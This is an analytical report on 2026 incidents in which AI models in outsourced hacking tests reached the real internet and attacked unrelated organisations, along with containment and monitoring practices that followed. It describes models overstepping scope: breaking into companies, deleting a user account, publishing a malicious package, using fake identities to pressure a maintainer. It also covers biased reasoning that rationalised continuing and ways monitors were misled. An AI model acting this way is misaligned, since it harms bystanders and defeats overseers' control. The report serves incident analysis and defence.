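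Each worker or task should have its own access key, which the platform keeps on its servers and never shows to the worker. The key should work only for named models, so that workers can't use a new model until someone adds it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* recommends addresses that outsiders can't predict, strong authentication and limits on the number of requests. The unpredictable address is the least important, because employees, logs and old documents can all reveal it, and the address alone should not be enough to use the model.

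Each worker should have a separate account so that logs link every conversation to one person. Reviewers can then look for a worker who returns to the same dangerous subject over several weeks, or whose account suddenly sends hundreds of messages an hour. Logs of unreleased models' answers are worth stealing, so the developer should keep them itself and give the labelling firm only what it needs to manage its staff.

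**Prompt removal of access.** In *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (Dempsey, 2026), the security research firm IANS advises companies to manage keys, addresses and departing contractors for preview models as strictly as access to their main systems. Breached.company claims that the Discord group used a contractor's credential that should have been replaced. The one business day that OpenAI's supplier terms allow may be acceptable for someone who compares saved answers, but it is too long for someone who can use an unreleased model without classifiers. Keys that expire at the end of each shift are safer because access ends even if the labelling firm forgets to report that someone has left.

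Workers also need a way to report flaws directly to the developer, and legal protection if they do. A labelling firm may be slow to pass on word of a flaw that could lose it a contract, and Anthropic learned of the API-key misuse only because someone outside the company told it.

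## How Irregular's test environments let models attack real companies

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the real internet during Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises. The models were supposed to attack a fictional company's simulated network, but broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests. The earliest known case dates from January, and Google's cases date from May.

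Anthropic used its own prompts and control software in environments that Irregular had built, while OpenAI and Google describe tests that Irregular ran. A developer that writes the prompt and holds the full transcripts has more chances to catch a fault than one that waits for a report.

### The instructions and the break-ins

Anthropic's prompts told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI says its models also received instructions ruling out internet access.

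It is less clear what Meta's and Google's models were told, because neither company appears to have published its prompt. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Irregular said that Google's Gemini was not supposed to have internet access, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account. Both statements concern how the tests were set up and don't show what the models were told. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini believed the real websites were part of the test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That would fit a prompt like Anthropic's but does not establish that Google used one.

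| Developer and model | What happened | Known harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model made its own target unreachable, then broke into an outside organisation's systems | Administrator access; changed settings; one person's personal information read | The model used up its text budget |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The model attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and user records taken; in one run, a user account deleted and chat histories read | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
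| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 outside systems ran the package; the model entered one security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Anthropic: internal research model | The model lost its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company | Files downloaded; remote-control software installed | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
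| OpenAI: unnamed | The model attacked a real website with the fictional target's name | Credentials found and used; no known impact beyond the site's own data | Not published |
| Meta: unnamed | The model broke into one company | Not published | Not published |
| Google: unnamed Gemini model, three runs | The model entered three companies' systems, one of which shared the fictional target's name | None, according to Google | The model stopped each time, according to Google |

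Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them, so the count overstates the harm. The Opus 4.7 runs did more harm to outsiders because they exposed the data of a real company's users.

Irregular's August 2026 account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says that models from several customers attacked the same real domain, so adding up the rows would not give the number of victims. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked may also be in OpenAI's or Google's row. Opus 4.7 found user accounts on that company's site with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there.

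### Six causes, and who could have prevented each

Five conditions contributed to most of the cases, and a faulty command in Anthropic's own software contributed to one more.

| Cause | Cases it helps to explain | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| An open network path | All | Irregular, by closing it; the developers, by testing for it |
| A fictional name that matched a real domain | Opus 4.7, OpenAI, at least one of Google's; unknown for Meta | Irregular |
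| No stated scope | All of Anthropic's; unknown for the others | Anthropic, which wrote its own prompts |
| Safeguards switched off | Anthropic's and OpenAI's; unknown for the others | The developers, but only by giving up part of the test |
| No effective live monitoring | Anthropic's; probably the others | Irregular and the developers |
| No working way to quit | Early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |

Irregular built the environments and was in the best position to seal them off from the internet. But Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped, and it could have done those checks itself.

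The models reached the internet in three ways. Opus 4.7's machine had a direct connection. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 went through the target machines, which had their own connections. A check that only tried to reach the internet from the model's starting machine would probably have caught only the direct connection. The check has to run from every machine in the exercise, including the targets, and with every credential the model could find.

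Irregular chose the fictional company's name and says it missed the match with a real domain because of "human oversight". It normally checks for such matches, but this domain was not widely known. It also notes that people register new domains all the time, so a name that was safe when an engineer designed the test may not be safe later.

A better name would have prevented only some of the attacks. In two of Google's cases, Gemini searched for the fictional company's name and found credentials that belonged to other companies. Mythos 5, the early Opus 4.6 and the research model attacked organisations for reasons unrelated to a shared name.

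None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems the model could attack or limited where it could look. Irregular says the instructions in its scenario gave the target's name and internal addresses. Both statements can be true, because telling a model where to find the target doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

Anthropic's later experiments cast some doubt on its view in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points shortly before it did harm and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came in between. The original run had 1,881 actions, so a single line about scope at the start might have had little effect by the end. It could still have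 prevented the model from choosing the plan at all, but the experiment did not test this.

**Safeguards.** Anthropic found that the classifiers on its later public models would have blocked all three incidents it tested, but within the first 7,000 tokens (pieces of text), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. This would have blocked the test before it began, so Anthropic had good reason to turn the classifiers off.

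Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner, and that both firms could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Irregular replies that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, and because the harmful actions usually came hundreds of steps into a test.

This argument is fair for software that looks for suspicious behaviour, but much weaker for network traffic. If a test is supposed to be sealed, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, whether or not it looks like an attack. Some escapes also happened early. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package around action 1,400, so an alert on outside connections would have left plenty of time to stop it.

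The early Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the exercise impossible. It identified the problem and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's software was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic later tested what the research model would have done with a working command and a promise of no penalty. It abandoned the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A working command would have taken almost no effort to provide and might have prevented two of the four incidents.

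### Where Anthropic and Irregular disagree

| Question | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the internet reachable? | A "misunderstanding" between the firms, and a misconfiguration | Unintended access; later, human error under time pressure |
| How many scenarios were involved? | A different one in each of its first three incidents, and another in the fourth | A "single evaluation scenario" |
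| Is internet access needed? | Its benefits for realism need weighing against the risks | Controlled access is "at times critical" |
| What do the incidents show about the models? | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Nothing particularly notable about any one model |

In July, Anthropic wrote of both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, without explaining how they were related. In its September assessment, it mentioned only a misconfiguration. A misunderstanding would mean that the two firms had different ideas about what the environment was supposed to do and shared the blame for not writing it down, while a misconfiguration would mean that they agreed on a sealed network and Irregular failed to provide it.

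Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, combined the two explanations in November, saying there was "a misunderstanding due to an error" and the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. That puts the network fault mainly on Irregular. He also said the fix was simple and the firm made it on "the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, because the early Opus 4.6 left by one of these paths in January and the research model used the same path in a run that, according to the model's reasoning, took place in June.

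Irregular's claim about a single scenario fits the attacks on the company with the matching name, but not Anthropic's other three incidents, which involved different exercises and victims. Irregular may mean that all the incidents had one technical cause, such as a missing block on traffic leaving its network. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported that Irregular's spokesperson spoke in August of "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". One missing block could have let models out of the test network in several exercises, but Irregular hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to check.

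Irregular's argument for controlled internet access is reasonable, since real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. But this does not explain the incidents. The access wasn't controlled, and Irregular agrees that these tests were supposed to run without internet access.

Irregular also stresses that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This is consistent with Anthropic's first count of six affected runs among 141,006. But Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer that ordered 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. The chance would be higher still for Irregular over a full year of testing several developers' models.

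### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, covered three incidents in six runs. In four of those runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The search that found these incidents had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, with which it had been discussing an independent review. Those transcripts included the January run of the early Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

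Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was far broader than the earlier one, but it still relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise misconduct by others.

The description of the harm changed too. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had deleted a user account and read users' chat histories. A correction on 10 September reduced the reported number of systems that the research model had entered from several to one.

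The more important change was to Anthropic's explanation of the models' behavior. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how far a model behaves as its developer intends.) On this account, the models attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the strong version of this claim because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

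The new assessment found two faults. Anthropic calls the first biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. The second is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models.

Mythos 5 was the worst case. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of its steps that way.

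The gap is large, but some of it may not be bias, because the separate copies saw the outputs without the earlier context. That context included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. A person who trusted that statement would also have been slower to believe that a website was real.

In a second experiment, Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the network was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real more often, rising from about 11% of restarts to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, the same as before. So its false belief that the target wasn't real can't fully account for what it did. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned that way of publishing the package, though in 22% of cases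 it looked for a simulated alternative.

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but mistakenly assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When the researchers asked whether the model had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always admitted that it had none. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate at which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading.

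The research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but this was probably luck. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, the run had been the encouraging example, and Anthropic had suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. The software running these tests is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

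Anthropic produced these findings about its own products and relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. It examined the January incident less closely than the others. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and was still investigating in early October, Tom's Guide reported.

### How far the blame moves to the developer

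The September assessment doesn't reduce Irregular's responsibility for the open network path. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Developers send models to a testing firm partly because they don't yet know how those models will behave, so the firm has to prepare for models that behave badly.

The assessment also describes a failure that was Anthropic's alone, since Irregular had no control over how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic had two versions of Mythos 5 to choose from. It had trained one partly on tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response is to give up. It released the other, which employees found much more usable but which scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out those training tasks was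 a mistake. It hasn't found a single root cause of the biased reasoning, so a different choice might have reduced the harm without preventing it.

Anthropic's pre-release tests also failed to reveal how badly the models might behave. None included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the surroundings were real. A model faces roughly these conditions when a test environment breaks, so a developer could have anticipated them.

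Irregular was therefore mainly responsible for the models getting out, though Anthropic shares the blame because it didn't check. Anthropic was mostly responsible for what the models did once outside, since it trained them, wrote the prompts without a scope and supplied the abort command that failed. Legal liability may be divided differently.

Google's account gives some support to this division. Gemini reportedly encountered the same fault in three runs and stopped each time after recognising a real company, while Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. But three runs are few, the case of Anthropic's research model shows that one good outcome can be luck, and Google hasn't published its transcripts. Gemini had also broken in before it stopped. Google says this was not misalignment because the model stopped, but Anthropic applied a stricter standard to its research model.

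No comparable assessment of OpenAI's or Meta's model is public, so it's unclear how much of the harm in their cases came from the model and how much from the test environment.

Developers may also share responsibility for the time pressure on evaluations. Lahav cited time pressure as a cause, and Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Anthropic's affected runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The longest would take up almost half of a 72-hour schedule, leaving little time to check the environment beforehand or read the logs afterwards. Irregular didn't say who set these deadlines, but developers decide when to release their models and could allow more time.

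### Criticism of Irregular and its promised white paper

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized Irregular's August account, saying there was "a lot of marketing spin in there", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He objected that Irregular counted several break-ins as one incident because they shared a cause. The account did not give the total number of incidents, any dates, or the names of those responsible for the fixes. Woodward said an outside reader could not test any of its claims.

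Woodward also noticed that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name. Human error would suggest a failure in its process, an obscure domain would suggest bad luck, and a newly registered domain would suggest that the name was safe at first. Irregular didn't say which applied. This matters because its proposed remedy, checking names again before each run, mainly helps if the domain was newly registered.

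Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, criticized Irregular's complaint about monitoring tools, since watching models is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". This is a little harsh, given that no testing firm had much experience with models that could work alone for 30 hours. But Irregular sold these tests as controlled simulations, so it was responsible for keeping them controlled.

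Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until 18 September. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. It may have meant only the customers that planned to comment, but readers could reasonably have concluded that no other customers were affected.

One outside commentary, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, approved of Irregular's response, which included fixing the fault and notifying the affected parties. It argued that buyers should be able to ask, months later, whether their tests ran on a faulty configuration. Such a right would have helped Anthropic, whose first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

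Irregular has answered its critics only in part. It did not respond to The Record's questions about the August account. Earlier that month, a spokesperson told Martin that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details" about whether other clients were affected. The spokesperson also stressed that no model had escaped a working sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack. The first point distinguishes these incidents from the Hugging Face break-in, which did involve an escape. The claim about sophistication is harder to accept for Mythos 5, which took hundreds of steps to get its package published. In September, Irregular said that it had resolved all known issues weeks earlier.

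Irregular promised a fuller answer in a white paper on how to contain and run hacking tests safely, including when a model should have internet access. It had told OpenAI about the paper by 4 August, and OpenAI said it would take part. Later that month Irregular again promised to publish the paper but gave no date. Anthropic has since set its own requirements for test partners without waiting for the paper.

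As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Irregular had published the white paper. In August it did publish a long essay by its chief executive, Lahav, which is easy to confuse with the white paper. *The End-State Fallacy* argues that AI is currently improving attacks faster than defences and proposes a strategy for closing the gap. Bloomberg reported in November that an 11,000-word post by Lahav, apparently this essay, did not cover the technical details of what had gone wrong.

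## Containing and monitoring tests run by an outside firm

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had paused these tests after the break-ins from Irregular's environments and resumed them with the practices in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

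The practices apply in full when a partner runs hacking tests with its own sandboxes, agents or control software. They don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards on. Hacking tests need stricter rules than most other tests because they reward a model for persistently working around obstacles. Firms also repeat them thousands of times, so even rare behaviour eventually appears. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had asked partners to commit to the practices. By September, it was calling them requirements for partners before testing begins.

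### The seven practices

Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the company checks that partners comply, so the ways to verify each practice below are this report's suggestions. The outside firm normally reaches the model through the developer's API, so the developer can read the prompts and answers and cut off access at any time.

1. Isolate the network. By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. A model can't misuse a key it can't read. The developer can review the firewall rules, and can set its API to accept the partner's key only from one agreed network address.

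2. Verify the isolation before every evaluation. A network that was sealed last month may be open today because someone changed a setting. The partner can test the connection from every machine in the exercise and send the developer the results. The developer can withhold the key until a clean result arrives, which makes the check hard to skip when time is short.

3. Check the sandbox itself for flaws. The model under test first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one. A connection test can't find this kind of weakness. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox in July through a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic recommends testing at length, and the arithmetic supports this. If a model finds a way out once in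 1,000 attempts, ten attempts have a 1% chance of revealing the flaw, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. The developer can count the attempts and read the transcripts.

4. Confirm that the task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, models often look for other routes, and some of those lead outside the test. The partner can show the developer a record of a person or a script completing the exercise by the intended route. But a check at the start isn't enough, because the early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable during its run. The control software should also end a run if the target goes down.

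5. State the scope as instructions. The prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It should tell the model "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the second sentence is false, and a model that believed it may decide that the real internet is part of the simulation. The instruction still applies either way. A developer can automatically compare each prompt with the agreed scope. It could also ask for reminders during long runs, but in Anthropic's replays their effect faded within a few steps.

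6. Monitor in real time. The monitor should cover the model's reasoning, its actions and its network traffic, and should know the scope of the exercise. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but in general it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, when it was too late to prevent harm. To verify the monitor, the developer can arrange a harmless connection outside the scope, without warning the staff on duty, and see whether an alarm follows.

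7. Stop on a breach. The monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Blocking one action may not be enough, because in a limited set of replays Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a block. The developer can measure how long a planted breach takes to end a run. It can also cut off the API itself, but that stops only the model. It would not have removed Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI.

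Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. When it searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found that models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

### UK AISI's test with open internet access

UK AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet, whereas the connection at Irregular was a mistake. In July 2026 the institute compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs of seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July.

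Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The institute had switched off the cyber classifiers.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful files. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

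The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public. A firm that allows internet access therefore has to clean up after each run, because what one model leaves behind through misconduct may help the next.

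The sandbox protected UK AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out into them, but the open connection left everyone else's systems exposed.

Anthropic's later practices would have addressed several weaknesses in this test. The models had unrestricted internet access and no explicit rule about how to use it. The institute's general security monitoring, rather than a monitor built for the evaluation, raised the alert after detecting data leaving through an anonymity network. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. Fixing the prompt alone would not have been enough, because in other runs the model had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope. The institute's technical report gives five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

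UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A developer could prevent a similar delay by making every approval for internet access expire when a new model arrives.

### The dispute over internet access

Access is meant to make the tests more realistic. Irregular argues that without it, "threat scenarios lose fidelity". UK AISI also wanted conditions close to those of a capable human attacker, and its models needed to download tools.

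A sealed test can also distort a model's behaviour. If engineers replace the internet with a crude imitation, the model may recognise that it is fake and act as it would in a game. Anthropic's newest models sometimes seemed to do this in the company's simulated exercises.

The argument for containment is that a failure harms outsiders who never agreed to take part. CyberScoop reported that some in the cybersecurity community criticised the companies for failing to design secure sandboxes. Anthropic now makes isolation the default. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. UK AISI says that internet access must now be "actively justified rather than a default".

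The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Irregular defends only controlled internet access. They still disagree about how much control is enough and who decides. It helps to ask what a particular test needs the internet for, since most of those needs can be met with something narrower. The alternatives below are largely inference.

| Why the model needs access | Narrower alternative | What the test loses |
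|---|---|---|
| To download tools | Copies of approved software inside the test network | Tools that nobody thought to include |
| To read technical documentation | Saved copies, or a monitored connection to a few listed sites | Obscure or very recent pages |
| To research the target | Invented web pages and staff profiles inside the test network | The size and disorder of the real internet |
| To act on live services | Simulated services, or real ones whose owners have agreed in writing | Reactions from people who don't know about the test |

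The case for realism is weakest in the last row. Testing whether a model can deceive an unsuspecting maintainer requires deceiving one, and a testing firm has no right to consent on that person's behalf.

For the other purposes, a developer could run most tests sealed and add a small number with limited internet access while a person watches each one. That person would have to watch closely, because at UK AISI's overall rate of 10 incidents in 122 runs, 50 such runs would produce about four incidents to stop. The developer should also treat a low score from a sealed test as a minimum, because a model with internet access might do better.

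### Why monitoring a hacking test is hard

An ordinary security monitor is of little use in a hacking test because the model is supposed to attack something. Anthropic's public cyber classifiers would have blocked its tests at the start. They also flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each of three break-ins, including many from before the model reached the internet.

A more lenient monitor can let too much through. Anthropic also tried the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, Claude Code. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. That model's run looked much like a normal exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block such exercises.

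The problem is worse when incidents are rare. Suppose a firm carries out 100,000 runs and 10 of them contain an incident. That is one in 10,000, the upper limit of the rate Irregular reported. A monitor that catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours, and because fewer than one in 100 would be real, staff may well start to dismiss real alarms too.

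| Illustration | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 runs, 10 incidents, 1% of other runs wrongly flagged | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The same runs, 0.01% wrongly flagged | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 122 runs, 10 incidents (UK AISI's numbers), 1% wrongly flagged | 9 | About 1 | 89% |

The same monitor would have been very useful at UK AISI's incident rate. A monitor's catch rate means little by itself, so a developer should also ask a testing firm how often its monitor flags harmless runs and how common incidents are in that type of test.

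Keeping false alarms to even 1% of harmless runs is hard when runs are long. In runs as long as Mythos 5's 1,881 actions, a monitor that judges each action separately could wrongly flag only about one action in 190,000. Ending runs automatically will also make the test underestimate the model if the monitor mostly stops runs in which the model tries something inventive.

Monitoring is much easier when a test is isolated, because any outside connection is then a breach, whatever its purpose. Once a firm permits general internet access, someone has to judge what each connection is for. This is a good reason to permit only a short list of sites, since a connection to any other site is still a clear breach.

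A monitor also needs more than one kind of evidence. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after a run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had done, and the monitor did not flag the actions alone. It therefore makes sense to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to check network traffic separately.

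Anthropic has since built a classifier for its own tests that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says that monitors of this type reliably catch the behaviour seen in the first three incidents, but it already knew about those incidents when it built them.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Monitoring a test while it runs can prevent harm. Searching old transcripts can only find harm that has already happened, but reviewers can spend weeks on the search and include tests that nobody was watching.

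Anthropic's first search, in July, missed the January break-in because the AI agent that chose which transcripts to read left out a set of them, so reading the chosen ones more carefully would not have helped.

The second search avoided that choice by starting with about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the company's own group for testing dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan for public network addresses and web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52, and Claude then read those.

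The design works because the first stage only checks a fact, which software can do with little compute. The second stage makes the more demanding judgement of whether hacking was permitted or a real attack, but only on the 2% of material left after the scan. Even so, if it wrongly flagged 1% of those transcripts, staff would have 92,000 to review, so it has to be far more selective than the monitor in the illustration.

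The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, at least on similar incidents. Its main weakness is that the second stage covers only the transcripts the first stage kept, so the search would have missed a break-in that left no recognisable address in the transcript. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the discarded transcripts.

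Testing firms could use the same design during a run. Software would check the network traffic against a simple rule, an AI model would review only the runs that broke the rule, and a person would decide on the few that remained. In a sealed test, the software should stop a run that breaks the rule before the review begins.

### What others changed, and the search for a shared standard

OpenAI, UK AISI and Irregular all announced changes in August, in varying detail.

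| | Internet access | Monitoring | Design of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will review how it assesses requests for access | Will review its expectations, including when to stop a test | Will review how it identifies risky tests and agrees their scope |
| UK AISI | Detailed network controls for its cyber ranges | A live monitor that can flag or block actions | Extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable |
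| Irregular | New protocols for setting up tests; wider standards left to a white paper | Several layers of detection; much more manual review | Set-up documented and agreed with each client; company names checked before each run |

UK AISI's plans are the most specific, and they closely match Anthropic's practices. The institute is also auditing its past evaluations. OpenAI announced a review of its rules but no new ones. Irregular promised to document each test's set-up with the client, which directly addresses the misunderstanding that Anthropic described. Irregular also wants firms to agree in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident, which would save time when several developers have used the same environment.

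On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. These practices are the closest thing to a shared standard. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

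*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Including implicit limits matters for cases like UK AISI's, where the models had no explicit rule about using the internet but clearly went beyond what the institute intended.

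The US practices allow some network access. Operators should limit traffic to a strict list of permitted destinations and send it through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is close to the compromise Irregular's argument requires. Operators should also use disposable infrastructure where possible, which would help prevent one run from passing leftover accounts and files to another. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

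The agencies also advise operators to prepare for safeguards to fail. Operators should try to defeat their own monitors, and place canaries (decoys that raise an alarm when touched) where an agent has no reason to go. They should have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor stops working, and should check the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms before restarting. Anthropic's list gives more detail on the test itself, such as how to word the prompt, so a developer would do well to use both sets of advice.

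Members of a NIST consortium commented on the practices, but their comments are not an agreement among developers to follow them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guidance on incident response and to convene a group on monitoring and containing agents.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale could help developers compare weaknesses in their safeguards, but it doesn't cover how to contain a test.

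As of early December 2026, the main developers and testing firms did not appear to have adopted a common containment standard. A developer that wants its testing firm to follow the US practices can write them into the contract, along with the right to see the results of each check.

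## Deploying models through cloud hosts and partners

A finished model can reach users in four main ways. The developer can run its own service on rented machines. A cloud company can sell the model on its own platform, as Amazon does on Bedrock, Microsoft on Foundry and Google on its Agent Platform. The developer can release the model only to partners it has approved. A consultancy or defence contractor can build the model into a client's systems. Developers often combine these routes. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 is available from Anthropic and on all three cloud platforms.

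The user types much the same request in each case, but the company running the model differs. This matters because that company can usually read the request, notice misuse and stop it.

### Who runs the model

A developer that runs its own service controls nearly everything except the building and the machines. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a version that customers buy through Amazon. AWS checks logins and sends the bills, while Anthropic runs the model on Amazon's machines and processes the prompts and answers. AWS calls the two companies independent data processors, which fits that split. But Anthropic may process requests outside AWS for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026.

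AWS runs the models on Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into an account owned by the Bedrock team. The team keeps one such account for each developer in each region. Developers can't access these accounts, so they see no logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there.

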